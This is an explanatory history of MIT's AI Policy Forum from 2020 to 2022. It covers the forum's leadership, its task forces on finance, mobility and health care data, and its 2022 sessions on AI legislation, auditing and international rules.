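# The MIT AI Policy Forum, 2020 to 2022, and what followed it

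## Why MIT set up the forum and what it promised in 2020

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched the AI Policy Forum in October 2020 to turn general principles for artificial intelligence into policies that governments could adopt. Researchers, officials and company executives worked on AI in finance, mobility and health care, and the forum held three public events, the last on 28 September 2022. The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, which convened the forum, now describes it in the past tense in *MIT AI Policy Forum*.

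AI policy, broadly, covers the laws, regulations and official guidance on how organisations build and use AI systems. It covers, for instance, whether a bank may use a model to refuse a loan automatically, or what a carmaker has to prove before it puts a driverless vehicle on the road.

### The college and the AI Policy Congress

MIT announced the college in October 2018, with a $350 million founding gift from Stephen Schwarzman, the chairman and chief executive of the investment firm Blackstone. MIT put the whole commitment at $1 billion, of which it had raised $650 million by then, and planned 50 new faculty posts. According to MIT News' *MIT reshapes itself to shape the future*, the college would also host forums where leaders from business, government, academia and journalism could examine advances in AI and help shape policy on its ethics. The AI Policy Forum closely fits that promise.

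Dobush (2019) reported in *MIT Is Dedicating a College to Stephen Schwarzman* that about 20 students, faculty and staff wanted MIT to cancel the new college's three-day launch celebration and apologise for inviting Henry Kissinger.

On 15 January 2019, before the college opened, two MIT groups hosted a forerunner of the forum, the first MIT AI Policy Congress. The groups were the Internet Policy Research Initiative, which works on technology policy, and the Quest for Intelligence, an AI research programme. The congress had 25 speakers and seven panels, according to MIT News' *AI, the law, and our future*. It took place alongside a two-day meeting of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that was then drafting its AI principles.

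R. David Edelman, a former Obama White House adviser who directed one of the policy initiative's projects, closed the day by questioning general rules for AI. He noted that medicine, criminal justice and transport fall under "very different bodies of law" and said "AI governance" might not be the right frame at all. The day's panels had raised different problems in different fields. US states make many of the rules for autonomous vehicles, so the law could change at each state line, while the researchers on the health panel mostly wanted better access to data. Insurers might also use AI predictions of future illness to refuse people cover. The economist Jason Furman thought the best remedy for this was an ordinary insurance rule, the ban on denying care because of pre-existing conditions, rather than an AI law.

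In *AI Policy Congress*, from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), the organisers concluded that principles are a necessary start and that concrete solutions come next, which require conversations within and across sectors. The forum later took this conclusion as its starting point. As the forum's first public event approached in 2021, the policy initiative described it in MIT CSAIL's *AI Policy Forum* as another major step in the effort begun at the congress.

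### What the principles left undecided

By late 2019, more than 90 public and private groups had published guidelines for AI ethics, but there was no consensus on what governments should do, according to Science|Business (2019). Anna Jobin, a researcher at ETH Zurich who had analysed the guidelines, told the publication that the work now had to turn to implementation. MIT's founders reached the same conclusion a year later. In the AI Policy Forum announcement, Daniel Huttenlocher, the college's dean, said, "We are not trying to develop another set of principles around AI." He instead offered policymakers "context and guidelines specific to a field of use."

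An official can accept all the usual principles (privacy, fairness, transparency, accountability) and still not know what to do when two of them conflict with each other, or when one conflicts with something else people care about. The AI Policy Forum's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) gives examples.

The first comes from health care, where protecting privacy may make a model less accurate, and lower accuracy could lead to deaths. For example, a hospital may want a model to find cancer on scans. The model generally learns better from many patients' records, drawn from varied populations and linked to what happened to each patient afterwards. If the hospital removes details from its records, or other hospitals decline to share theirs, the model can have less to learn from and miss more tumours. A rule that requires the hospital to respect privacy doesn't specify how to weigh one patient's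 confidentiality against another patient's missed diagnosis.

Attendees at the congress had already heard a version of this argument. Regina Barzilay, an MIT professor who uses machine learning to read mammograms, said policy could help with access to more data and with testing across populations. Tom Price, a former US health secretary, thought the answer was de-identified data, meaning personal records with the identifying details removed. Some MIT researchers in the audience objected that truly anonymous patient data is virtually impossible to make. Daniel Weitzner, who founded the policy initiative, then suggested instead deciding which uses of the data are permissible and holding organisations accountable for what they do with it. His proposal does not resolve the conflict, but a health ministry could write it into a rule, and the forum wanted more proposals of that kind.

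The forum's second example is a conflict between two AI principles, explainability and fairness. Its organisers wrote that in some contexts, more explainable models may classify people less fairly. They didn't give a specific case, but lending offers a hypothetical one. A bank that scores applicants on four factors can tell a rejected customer exactly why, and the customer can dispute it. Those factors may suit most applicants but misjudge a smaller group whose reliability shows up elsewhere, such as in years of rent paid on time. Adding thirty more factors may correct the error, but hardly anyone could then explain the decision. The organisers asked, "Who decides what is the right choice here, and how?" They also mentioned a conflict with a goal outside AI ethics, since new computing techniques bring a growing carbon footprint.

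All of these examples are qualified by the word "may". Better privacy does not always reduce accuracy, and a simple model is sometimes the fairer one. That uncertainty probably helps the forum's case for working sector by sector, since people have to find out how severe the conflict is in a particular use before they can decide what to give up. Assessing the conflict is largely technical work, but deciding what to give up is a political choice. Martin Schmidt, then MIT's provost, gave the forum both jobs in the AI Policy Forum announcement. It had to understand the trade-offs, then look for technical tools and "policy levers" that could deal with them. A better technique might reduce the conflict, and a regulation or a standard could then settle what remained.

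The organisers proposed to explain the trade-offs, specify the options and suggest criteria for choosing between them, while leaving the choice to governments and companies.

### The plan of October 2020

Schmidt and Huttenlocher told the MIT community about the forum in an email on 19 October 2020. They had designed it as a yearlong process.

Task forces would start work in late 2020 and early 2021. An MIT researcher would chair each one, and its members would be technical and policy experts from around the world. Each would run for several months and hold at least one workshop. It would then present a report, the college's communications director, Terri Park, told MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (*Schwarzman College of Computing launches AI Policy Forum*, 2020).

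The reports would feed into an AI Policy Framework, the forum's main promised product. In October 2020 MIT defined it as "a dynamic assessment tool" that governments could use to gauge progress on their AI policy goals. It would also guide them in applying best practices that suited their national priorities. MIT planned a summit for 6 and 7 May 2021, most likely online, to review the task forces' progress. A follow-on event at MIT in autumn 2021, based on the task forces' research, would bring together leaders from different sectors and countries.

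MIT first announced task forces on finance and mobility only, and promised more during 2021. Park gave The Tech a list of five subjects: mobility, finance, health care, climate change and food supply. By 2021 the organisers had settled on mobility, finance and health care, the same three sectors the college lists in its account of the finished project. Climate change appears in the forum's published questions and answers only as the carbon footprint example. The forum's pages give no reason for the shorter list.

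Other parts of the plan changed within months. The framework had been meant as a tool for gauging progress, but the 2021 text described "a broad analytical toolkit" with sector-specific information on emerging issues, possible policy levers and the trade-offs that decision makers were likely to face. This version was closer to the founders' own argument about trade-offs. It was also easier to deliver, because it could lay out options without giving governments a scale to measure their progress. The organisers also renamed the May 2021 event from a summit to a symposium and moved the summit to later in the year, though it eventually took place in September 2022. The AI Policy Forum later began to describe itself as working in "yearlong cycles", each with its own set of topics and a capstone event at the end, so what had begun as a single year's work became open-ended.

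The forum kept the idea of separate policies for separate uses. Before the May 2021 symposium, MIT News told reporters that a single national AI policy was unlikely and that the forum's recommendations would address the different ways people encounter AI.

MIT said in its announcement that the forum would succeed if it brought technical experts and policymakers closer together, turned agreement on principles into practical results, and made it easier for people and machines to trust each other. The organisers later reworded the last test on the AI Policy Forum's *About* page as "deeper trust of humans in AI technology". It is hard to see how an outsider could check any of these tests, and trust is an odd aim unless the systems have to deserve it. At the launch, The Tech quoted a firmer standard from the forum's website, which was real impact on AI policy, "as measured by clear action from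 governments and companies". A reader can look for a law, a regulation or a changed company practice and ask whether the forum contributed to it.

### Who ran it

Huttenlocher chaired the forum. A computer scientist with a PhD from MIT, he had spent most of his career at Cornell University, where he became the founding dean of Cornell Tech, its graduate school in New York City. He had also worked for 12 years as a scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center and co-founded a financial technology company in 2000. When MIT named him the first dean of its Schwarzman College of Computing in February 2019, he chaired the board of the MacArthur Foundation, a large American philanthropy, and sat on the boards of Amazon and Corning, according to MIT News' *Dan Huttenlocher named inaugural dean of MIT Schwarzman College of Computing*.

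Aleksander Madry, Asu Ozdaglar and Luis Videgaray led the forum with him, though their titles changed. MIT News' *Exploring emerging topics in artificial intelligence policy* listed Madry as "faculty co-lead" in June 2022, and MIT News' *Q&A* listed all three as co-chairs that September.

Madry, a professor of computing, studies why machine-learning models fail and how to make them reliable enough to use. Part of his research concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them. He told MIT News that models' "complete vulnerability" to such inputs was an "eye-opening finding", because it showed that the models had not really solved the problem their makers set. He directed the MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning. His biography in the congressional record, *Dr. Aleksander Mądry, MIT* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023), still listed him as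 a co-lead of the forum in March 2023.

Ozdaglar was the college's deputy dean of academics and headed MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science. Her research, as listed in MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Asu Ozdaglar*, covers optimisation, game theory and networks, including how risk spreads through a connected system, a subject of interest to financial regulators. In 2022 she said the forum worked "behind the scenes" with small groups on specific questions, then presented some of the possible solutions at larger gatherings.

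Videgaray was the one with government experience, having served as Mexico's finance minister from 2012 to 2016 and foreign minister from 2017 to 2018. He has an MIT doctorate in economics, and in July 2019 he returned to MIT as a senior lecturer and director of the AI Policy for the World Project, a joint effort of the college and the MIT Sloan School of Management. In MIT News' *Visiting lecturer to spearhead project exploring the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, he described plans for a year-long study of how geopolitics affects the development and use of AI, with a conference in spring 2020 and a final report of recommendations for governments, businesses, international organisations and universities. The project's guiding principles were democratic values, diversity and inclusion, and de-escalation.

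Videgaray was particularly concerned about poor countries, which would adopt AI without having developed it and had little part in the discussion. He also feared that countries with loose data rules might gain a competitive edge, and that governments trying to win would then neglect privacy and bias. The forum organized its work on AI by sector, whereas his project had organized it by country and political system. He kept his project title for years, and *The Race to Regulate AI* (Markus' Academy, April 2024) still used it to introduce him.

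His appointment drew a protest shortly before the forum's launch. In September 2020 four recent MIT graduates published an open letter in The Tech, *Why Luis Videgaray must leave MIT* (2020), calling on MIT to end his posts over allegations of corruption in Mexico. They acknowledged that a court might never find him guilty, but argued that the accusations undermined his moral authority to lead research on AI policy. Schmidt, Schmittlein and Huttenlocher defended him in *Provost and deans of Sloan and College of Computing respond to letter* (2020), writing that he had publicly rejected the allegations, that nobody had filed charges against him and that MIT was following the legal reviews in Mexico closely. They also called him part of MIT's efforts "to create a global collaboration on AI policy". MIT announced the forum the following month, describing it as a "global collaboration".

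Alongside these four, the forum had a steering committee and a smaller leadership group. The AI Policy Forum's *People* page, which is undated but links to the 2022 summit, lists 22 names across both groups. Seven worked at MIT, including Weitzner and the economist Simon Johnson. Like Videgaray, Julie Bishop had held high office, as Australia's foreign minister. Andrew Wyckoff, who had spoken at the 2019 congress, came from the OECD, and Caroline Freund came from the World Bank. Most of the others were academics, at universities that included Harvard, Oxford, Tokyo and Nairobi. Several of them also had government experience, including Bitange Ndemo of Nairobi, who had been the top civil servant in Kenya's information ministry. Clyde Vanel, a New York State assemblyman, was the only serving legislator.

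James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, held the only business seat. Amy Stursberg, the chief executive of the Stephen A. Schwarzman Foundation, held another seat, so the college's donor had a representative on the body that steered its policy work. The list includes nobody from a consumer, labour or civil-liberties group. MIT had said the task forces would help define a role for civil society, and the 2019 congress had included the American Civil Liberties Union.

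Little is public about the forum's money or staff. Its organisers named no funder or budget in the announcement or the FAQ, and it is unclear whether any of Schwarzman's gift paid for the forum. They wrote that many people from MIT and beyond were "dedicating their time", which suggests that at least some of the work was voluntary or done on top of other jobs. They also referred readers to a planning group on the list of people, but the surviving list shows no such group and no staff.

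## The task forces on finance, mobility and health care, 2020 to 2022

The forum's organisers chose the three sectors but let each task force pick the issues within its own, according to the MIT AI Policy Forum's *AI Policy Topics*. At the launch, MIT promised that every group would "produce results that inform concrete public policies", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Only the health care work led to proposals that outsiders can still read about in any detail. For finance and mobility, the available record consists of the name of one co-chair for each, a list of speakers, and what the forum's leaders said and taught about the subjects elsewhere.

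### The first symposium, May 2021

The task forces first presented their work in public on 6 and 7 May 2021, at an online symposium of two half-day sessions. MIT CSAIL called it a "preview". MIT said in a press notice, MIT News' *MIT researchers*, that the forum's leaders would present preliminary findings and policy recommendations in all three sectors, and listed 19 speakers.

| Role | Speakers |
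|---|---|
| MIT leadership | Martin Schmidt, provost; Daniel Huttenlocher, dean of the college and chair of the forum |
| MIT researchers and lecturers | Regina Barzilay (AI and health), R. David Edelman (technology policy), Andrew Lo (finance), Aleksander Madry (computer science), Julie Shah (aeronautics and the ethics of computing), Luis Videgaray (AI policy), Daniel Weitzner (internet policy) |
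| Government and international bodies | Darran Anderson, Texas Department of Transportation; Andrew Wyckoff, OECD |
| Companies | Nat Beuse, Aurora; Laura Major, Motional; Manuela Veloso, JP Morgan Chase; Stephanie Lee, BlackRock |
| Other universities | Julie Bishop, Australian National University; Martha Minow, Harvard; Alejandro Poiré, Monterrey Tec; Ngaire Woods, Oxford |

Aurora and Motional develop driverless vehicles, so mobility and finance each had two company speakers. Beuse had also been the US transport department's head safety regulator for autonomous vehicles, and Poiré had been Mexico's interior secretary. MIT had promised state and federal regulators as well as advocates, but Anderson was the only person on the list then working for a government, and nobody on it came from an advocacy group. Others may have taken part from the audience.

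MIT's press notice did not include the recommendations, and no written version of them has turned up. MIT recorded at least some of the panels. Its *Week 6* (2021), the notes for an October class on AI policy, told students to watch the mobility task force's panel from the symposium. The recordings are probably the fullest account of what the task forces proposed that spring.

### Finance and the refused loan

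Madry co-chaired the finance task force, according to the AI Policy Forum. Neither the forum's list of people nor its list of 2022 speakers includes a second finance co-chair. Lo, Veloso and Lee were the finance specialists at the first symposium, but it is unclear whether any of them sat on the task force.

Videgaray later stated the problem best, in the September 2022 interview that he, Madry and Ozdaglar gave to MIT News. He spoke as a co-chair of the forum and did not present his remarks as the task force's findings. His example was rejected loan applications. In the United States and many other countries, the lender has to tell the customer the reason for the rejection, and Videgaray thought banks' ability to do so was becoming "tenuous" as they handed the decision to machine-learning models.

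In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or failed to meet the lender's internal standards.

If a small credit union uses a traditional scorecard and turns someone down for a car loan, a loan officer can see, for example, that two missed card payments took 40 points off the applicant's score and a short time in the current job took off another 15. The credit union gives those reasons in its letter to the applicant. A machine-learning model may use hundreds of inputs, and the weight of each can depend on the others, so the officer can't read the reasons off a list of points. A missed payment might count heavily against someone with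 a short credit history and hardly at all against someone else.

The credit union would then need a second program to estimate what drove the decision, for instance by changing one input at a time and measuring how the score changes. Two such programs can rank the reasons differently, particularly when inputs are correlated, as income and rent often are. The letter might give a plausible reason that had little to do with the refusal, and the applicant could spend a year trying to fix a problem that hardly affected the decision.

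Explaining a lending decision is harder if the credit union did not build the model. Videgaray said that financial technology companies were supplying underwriting tools to other institutions, from large banks to local credit unions. The credit union still owes its customer an explanation, but the supplier has the model and may treat its workings as a trade secret. Staff can copy out the reasons the supplier's software produces without being able to check them. Videgaray asked who is accountable after several layers of outsourcing, a question Madry later took to Congress.

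He suggested that finance might need "new standards and expectations, as well as tools to meet these legal requirements." Better tools would help lenders comply with the existing duty, but new expectations could mean accepting looser explanations because the models are complicated.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, took the stricter position. Under its 2023 guidance on credit denials involving AI, lenders "must use specific and accurate reasons", according to written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2025). On that reading, a lender cannot justify a vague denial letter by saying its model is complicated, and it cannot lawfully send a denial without knowing why the model refused the applicant.

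Lenders must still give customers reasons in 2026, but the guidance is less secure because the bureau can withdraw it without asking Congress. The witness, writing in September 2025, described the guidance as progress made under the previous administration. If the bureau withdrew it, the duty to give reasons would remain, but lenders would lose the bureau's account of how the Act applies to AI.

FinRegLab, a research group that studies financial technology, assessed how well the available software can help lenders explain refusals and check for discrimination. In Stanford HAI's *AI & Financial Services*, the Stanford economist Laura Blattner also called for tools that would let lenders send consumers accurate notices. She thought long-standing regulation had forced financial firms to think about trustworthy AI earlier than other industries. If she was right, finance was a sensible place for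 the forum to start, since regulators there already had a rule to test the models against.

### Mobility: safety, access and jobs

Edelman, who had doubted at the 2019 congress that "AI governance" was a useful frame, co-chaired the mobility task force, according to the MIT AI Policy Forum's *AI Policy Forum Symposium 2022*. As with finance, neither the name of the other co-chair nor a written list of the group's questions has been found.

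The October 2021 class, in which Madry and Videgaray both lectured, gives some idea of how people close to the forum approached the subject. After watching the task force's panel, the students played officials at three agencies of the US Department of Transportation, and each agency had a real company's product to judge. Students at the road safety agency judged Nuro's R2, a small delivery vehicle with no room for a passenger. Those at the trucking regulator judged TuSimple's driverless lorry for long-haul freight, and those at the aviation regulator judged delivery drones from Wing, a subsidiary of Google's parent company.

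MIT's instructors asked each group to weigh safety, economic growth, convenience or nuisance to consumers, inequality and the effect on jobs. The students could approve the product, approve it with conditions, allow only testing, or refuse it for now, and they had to give a public-interest reason for their choice. They also had to consider how their answer might change as the technology improved. The exercise resembles the guidance the forum had promised governments, but it was designed for teaching, and no evidence links its wording to the task force's conclusions.

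A driverless car that keeps a long gap to the car in front is less likely to hit it, but if every car does the same, fewer fit on the road and traffic slows. The forum discussed this trade-off between safety and traffic flow at its second symposium in May 2022. It also asked whether autonomous vehicles would reach underserved people and fit in with public transport. Companies will tend to launch in dense, wealthy districts with good roads, so underserved people are unlikely to get access unless it is a condition of a permit or subsidy.

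The most relevant MIT work on jobs came from a separate group, the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future. In July 2020, before the forum existed, it published a brief on autonomous vehicles and employment. The group predicted that vehicles with no safety driver would need at least a decade to spread over large areas, and longer in rural places and cold climates, according to ITS Digest's *Widespread Autonomous Driving a Decade Away or More* (2020). The pace matters for employment policy because if driverless lorries arrive one region at a time, many drivers can retire or retrain before their own routes are automated.

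The vehicles have improved a lot since then. In the talk *RoboTaxi Reboot*, Moavenzadeh (2026), executive director of the MIT Mobility Initiative, described the technology as "not ready" in 2016 and mature by 2025. The 2020 forecast could still turn out right, because it was about coverage of large areas, and a mature robotaxi may serve only a few cities.

The U.S. Department of Transportation has since taken advice on similar questions from a 27-member committee drawn from academia, local government, industry and labour. The forum's 2021 speaker list, by contrast, had no union representative. The committee saw large potential gains in safety and mobility from AI, according to MIT AgeLab's *Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee Delivers Report to U.S. Department of Transportation*.

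### Health care: the argument over patient data

Health care is the only sector for which both co-chairs are documented. They were Barzilay, who builds cancer-detection models, and Weitzner, who had argued at the 2019 congress for regulating how people use patient data. In the MIT AI Policy Forum's *AI Policy for Healthcare*, the group said it would study equity, data access and privacy, safety and reliability, and "immunology and global health surveillance".

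The detailed work was on data access. Marzyeh Ghassemi and David Sontag, both MIT professors who apply machine learning to medicine, organised it with Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at the University of California, Berkeley. They ran a series of sessions called AIPF Health Wide Reach to find out how to lower the barriers to good health data while respecting patients' privacy.

Ghassemi had already described the problem in an August 2021 HFMA article, *Healthcare AI experts discuss the need to improve data accessibility and validation*. People often asked her why researchers in her field built so many models to predict deaths in intensive care. She answered, "We are looking where the light is shining." Few other data sets were open to these researchers.

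For Health Wide Reach, the organisers brought together experts in AI, policy and health from several countries. Each expert gave a presentation on a subject they knew and had to propose a concrete policy to go with it. The presentations covered existing projects that share data successfully, ways of giving researchers limited access, demonstrations of what AI could gain from better data, technical protections for privacy, infrastructure, and law and funding. The group presented its findings at the May 2022 symposium, and MIT News summarised them the following month.

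The group found that researchers need more data. It recommended that governments update their regulations to make it easier to use safe harbours like those in the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law. It also recommended that governments expand funding for private health institutions to curate data sets.

A safe harbour is a set of steps that keeps an organisation within the law if it follows them. HIPAA's safe harbour for de-identified data lists 18 kinds of detail to remove, including names, most dates and precise addresses. A hospital that has removed them, and knows of no way to identify patients from what remains, can share the records without asking each patient. This appeals to hospital lawyers because it gives them certainty. But some of the removed details are useful. Exact dates, for example, help in tracking an outbreak. The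 published summary doesn't make clear whether the group wanted to change HIPAA's list, make this kind of protection easier to rely on, or add similar protections to other laws.

The group's second finding concerned barriers to using existing data, and it recommended fewer obstacles to research on health data that the federal government has created. Ghassemi argued that if a federal body paid for the data, the steps for getting access should be easy to establish, which would also open research to a wider range of people. In July 2026 the US health department was still considering how to run a shared collection of datasets, the subject of ASPE's *Governance Considerations for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (2026).

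The best evidence for the organisers' case comes from a study by Obermeyer and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who sat on the forum's steering committee. *Health Data Platforms* describes how they trained a model on emergency-department records from a large hospital to predict which patients' heart tests would find a blocked artery. Doctors were testing patients who didn't need it and failing to test others who did. If a year of life is worth $150,000, the hospital should have dropped 62% of its tests. Yet doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the top tenth for predicted risk. Among the highest-risk patients they did not test, 15.6% had a serious cardiac event within 30 days.

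The study took more than eight years. The authors blame much of that on difficulty getting data, and an even larger share on themselves. Both taught at the same university, but only the one who also worked for its affiliated hospital could use the records. Any analyst they wanted had to become a hospital employee too. The hospital had stored the heart tracings as PDF images, so when the authors finally found them, they had to write code to convert the images back into numbers.

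The obvious objection is privacy. Patients gave these details to a doctor, and removing names may not make the records anonymous, as MIT researchers had argued in 2019. Mullainathan and Obermeyer concede that someone could reconstruct a patient's face from a head scan.

They reply that good de-identification methods and secure computing systems already exist, so privacy "cannot be the only barrier". In their view, no single hospital has a reason to act, since it bears the cost of preparing data while the benefits go to everyone. That seems right, but it shows only that privacy is not the whole explanation. A patient might also object to a company profiting from the records, however well the names are hidden. Their argument also supports the group's proposal on funding more than the one on HIPAA, because loosening a privacy rule would not cover a hospital's cost of cleaning its files.

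Both men disclosed that they co-founded and hold equity in Dandelion Health, a company that prepares hospital data for firms developing medical AI. Easier data sharing would therefore be good for one organiser's business. Dandelion's chief executive, Elliott Green, spoke on the forum's health data panel in May 2022. The company removes identifying details before the data leaves the hospital system, then leases access inside a secure system instead of selling copies. This partly answers the privacy objection, because Dandelion can see who is using the data and cut off their access.

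Ghassemi acknowledged the conflict at the 2022 symposium, saying that "you can't satisfy all levers or buttons at once", and the group recommended carefully examining the ethical principles behind data sharing. Another group of researchers, quoted in The Living Library's *Global healthcare fairness*, went further, arguing that the risk of identifying patients will never be zero and that society has to decide how much of it to accept. The published summary of Health Wide Reach does not give a figure for acceptable risk or identify who should set one.

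### The promised reports and the framework

MIT News wrote in June 2022 that a report summarising the Health Wide Reach recommendations "will be released soon". No copy has turned up of that report, of the reports that the finance, mobility and health care task forces were to present, or of the AI Policy Framework that would have drawn on the task forces' reports. MIT later published a framework for governing AI, but it came from a separate ad hoc committee, as MIT EECS reported in *MIT group releases white papers on governance of AI*.

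People looking for the forum's output at the time seem to have found only events. The day after the September 2022 summit, OODA Loop, a research site on technology and security, compiled the forum's public resources for its readers. It looked forward to using the forum's "frameworks and recommendations", but it could list only videos and descriptions of events. The items in MIT AI Policy Forum's *News* are press coverage and an interview, and the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's account of the project lists three events and no publications.

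The task forces may still have written their reports. The forum did much of its work in private, and a task force could have sent a paper directly to officials or circulated an unfinished draft. Without the documents, though, an official who missed the 2021 symposium would have had no text to work from on driverless vehicles or lending, and only a few paragraphs in a news article on health data.

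## The 2022 symposium and summit

In 2022 the forum widened its public programme beyond finance, mobility and health care. Two of the four panels at its second symposium, held online on 19 May, covered how to write an AI law and how to audit AI systems, which are problems common to every sector. The summit on 28 September added international rules and social media. MIT recorded both events, but the published articles cover only some of the speakers. The written record of the other sessions is a list of names and a paragraph of questions.

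### How to write an AI law

Governments had started to legislate by then. The US Congress had passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and China had introduced several regulations. These laws had little in common. The American one, for instance, coordinates federal research, while the European one restricts what companies may sell. Videgaray told MIT News shortly before the symposium that people would disagree about what makes an AI law good, but that anyone drafting one has to make certain design choices, three of which he named.

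A government has to decide whether its rules will be binding or voluntary. The AI Act is binding and carries penalties, while the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary. An agency can revise voluntary guidance quickly, but companies can ignore it, including those that need it most.

The drafters also choose between horizontal rules, which apply to AI in every sector, and vertical rules, which apply to one sector, such as a rule on how banks explain refused loans. The forum had organised its own work vertically. A law can combine the two approaches. The AI Act is horizontal, but it sets heavier duties for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place.

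The remaining choice Videgaray described was whether to regulate what goes into an AI system, mainly its training data, or what comes out. His example of regulating outputs was disparate impact, a doctrine in American discrimination law. Suppose a lender deletes race from its training data, but its model relies heavily on postcodes and approves 60 of every 100 white applicants and 40 of every 100 black applicants. The lender has obeyed a rule against using race as an input. Under disparate impact, it would still have to justify relying on postcodes because of the gap in approvals, even if nobody meant to discriminate. An output rule can catch harm from causes its drafters didn't foresee, but often only after the lender has turned people away.

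Huttenlocher asked three panellists what makes a good AI law. They were Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor; Eva Kaili, then a vice president of the European Parliament; and Bitange Ndemo, who sat on one of the forum's advisory groups. An advance notice from the MIT AI Hardware Program also named Ro Khanna, a US congressman, but the forum's final page does not list him.

Zittrain thought the internet's early years had shown the limits of self-regulation, since companies struggled to balance their own interests with those of their industry and the public. According to MIT News, he suggested that elected governments should perhaps get involved early. In his view, regulation seems to have two phases, "too early to tell" and "too late to do anything about it". Most people would put AI in the early phase, he said, but since there is no middle phase, it might need some regulation anyway.

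Social media is an example of this difficulty. Few legislators in 2006 would have thought to regulate how a social network ranked its posts, and by the time many of them wanted to, billions of people and a large advertising market depended on the ranking. Zittrain's argument is a reason to act before the evidence is in, but a government can't work out from it what to do. The argument is strongest for measures that are easy to reverse or useful in any case, such as making companies report accidents.

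Kaili said that Europeans who take a medicine know somebody has checked it, and that "we have to achieve the same with AI." She expected trust to lead people to use more AI applications, which would generate more data to improve them.

The comparison suits some AI systems better than others. A medicine is a fixed substance that a regulator approves for particular conditions. Software that reads mammograms is fairly similar, because a regulator can test it on scans with known diagnoses. But a developer may change a general-purpose model every few months, and customers may use it for tasks on which nobody has tested it.

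Ndemo's test for trusted AI was consistency, just as people come to trust someone who always tells the truth. Inspectors can use today's test results to predict how a consistent model will behave next month. But consistency isn't enough, because a model could consistently reject good applicants from one district.

### Auditing a model that someone else built

Kaili's proposal depends on someone being able to do the checking. The MIT AI Policy Forum wrote that there was a "growing consensus" for putting audits and monitoring at the core of AI regulation, but that nobody was sure how to do either at scale. Videgaray moderated a panel on this problem. The panelists were Madry, Elham Tabassi of NIST, Diane Lye of the bank Capital One and Renaud Vedel, who coordinated AI policy for the French government.

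No written account of their discussion has turned up, but Madry had described the difficulty to MIT News the week before. He said that organisations were outsourcing both the data for their models and the training, which split responsibility between several businesses and created risks at the "seams", and that very large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 made this worse.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a retailer's software for sorting job applications is fair to older people. The retailer rents the software from a small vendor, which built it on another company's large model. The retailer can show the auditor who got an interview, but not why the software ranked the applicants as it did. The vendor can show the instructions it gave the model, but has never seen the training data. The model's developer has the data, but may not know that anyone is using the model to sort job applications.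 All three could pass an audit of their own part even if the finished product gives lower rankings to anyone who left school before 1990.

A very large model is also hard to audit because no set of test questions covers every use of a model that writes, translates and summarises. Auditors could check each product separately, but if 1,000 companies build on one model and its developer updates it four times a year, that might take 4,000 audits a year. Auditing only the underlying model would be much cheaper, but the auditors would miss whatever the companies had added.

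Legislators have since answered part of this. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act and restrict their market access. It can also fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). No evidence connects the forum with either law. Both measures apply to model developers, so an Illinois audit would not show whether the retailer's own software is fair to older applicants.

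The symposium's other two panels each covered a single sector. The health panel discussed data sharing and privacy, the subject of Health Wide Reach. The autonomous vehicle panel, moderated by MIT's Jinhua Zhao, included Emilio Frazzoli of ETH Zurich, Dawn Woodard of LinkedIn, and executives from the robotaxi companies Cruise and Zoox. The forum asked them about access, congestion, and how the industry could keep innovating while the public learned to trust it. Ozdaglar had told MIT News that it was unclear whether fully autonomous driving would be feasible soon, or how anyone could guarantee its safety.

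### The September summit

The summit was one day of online conversations and panels. insideHPC's advance notice, *MIT AI Policy Forum Virtual Summit* (2022), named UNESCO head Audrey Azoulay and US commerce under secretary Laurie Locascio among the speakers. Neither appears in the session list alongside the videos in OODA Loop's *From AI Principles to AI Practice at a Global Scale*, so they probably did not take part.

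Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, opened the day in conversation with Georgia Perakis, an associate dean of the college. No written account of his remarks has turned up.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, then spoke with Madry. He said that society had not worked out what it wanted from AI, which made it hard to decide on rules. Walsh reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt on the challenges of regulating AI* that Schmidt suggested starting with a working group of 10 to 20 people to draw up a list of possible rules. The list might include making hate speech illegal, distinguishing humans from bots and publishing all algorithms. He doubted that chief executives, who are "driven by revenue", would agree to such a list.

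Schmidt also wanted every country to have a plan for winning at AI alongside its plan for regulating it. He admired Europe's long-term investment in physics, such as the CERN particle accelerator, but thought its failure to invest in AI on that scale was "a huge mistake". He thought the EU's data protection law guards consumers' data well, but that the cost of complying with it stifles innovation. Walsh noted that Schmidt had recently attracted attention for not publicly disclosing his investments in several AI start-ups while he chaired a national commission on AI.

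He was dismissive about bias, saying academics wrote about it because it was the problem they could frame. He expected smaller data sets and zero-shot learning, in which a model does a task without having seen examples of it, to fix the problem. He thought the "real issue" was that people could use AI to manipulate information and so human behaviour. His confidence about bias seems too high. A model that has seen no examples of a task has still learned from other data, and can carry over any prejudice in it. Losing a loan or a job because of a biased model is also a harm that has nothing to do with misinformation.

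The first afternoon panel discussed whether countries could agree on AI treaties and what to do when their laws conflict. For example, one country might require a company to keep the personal data behind every decision for auditors, while another requires it to delete that data promptly. Tabassi returned as a panelist, joined by Angela Kane of the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, an Oxford law professor, moderated. Between the panels, MIT's president, L. Rafael Reif, and Schwarzman, the college's donor, discussed AI in education and business.

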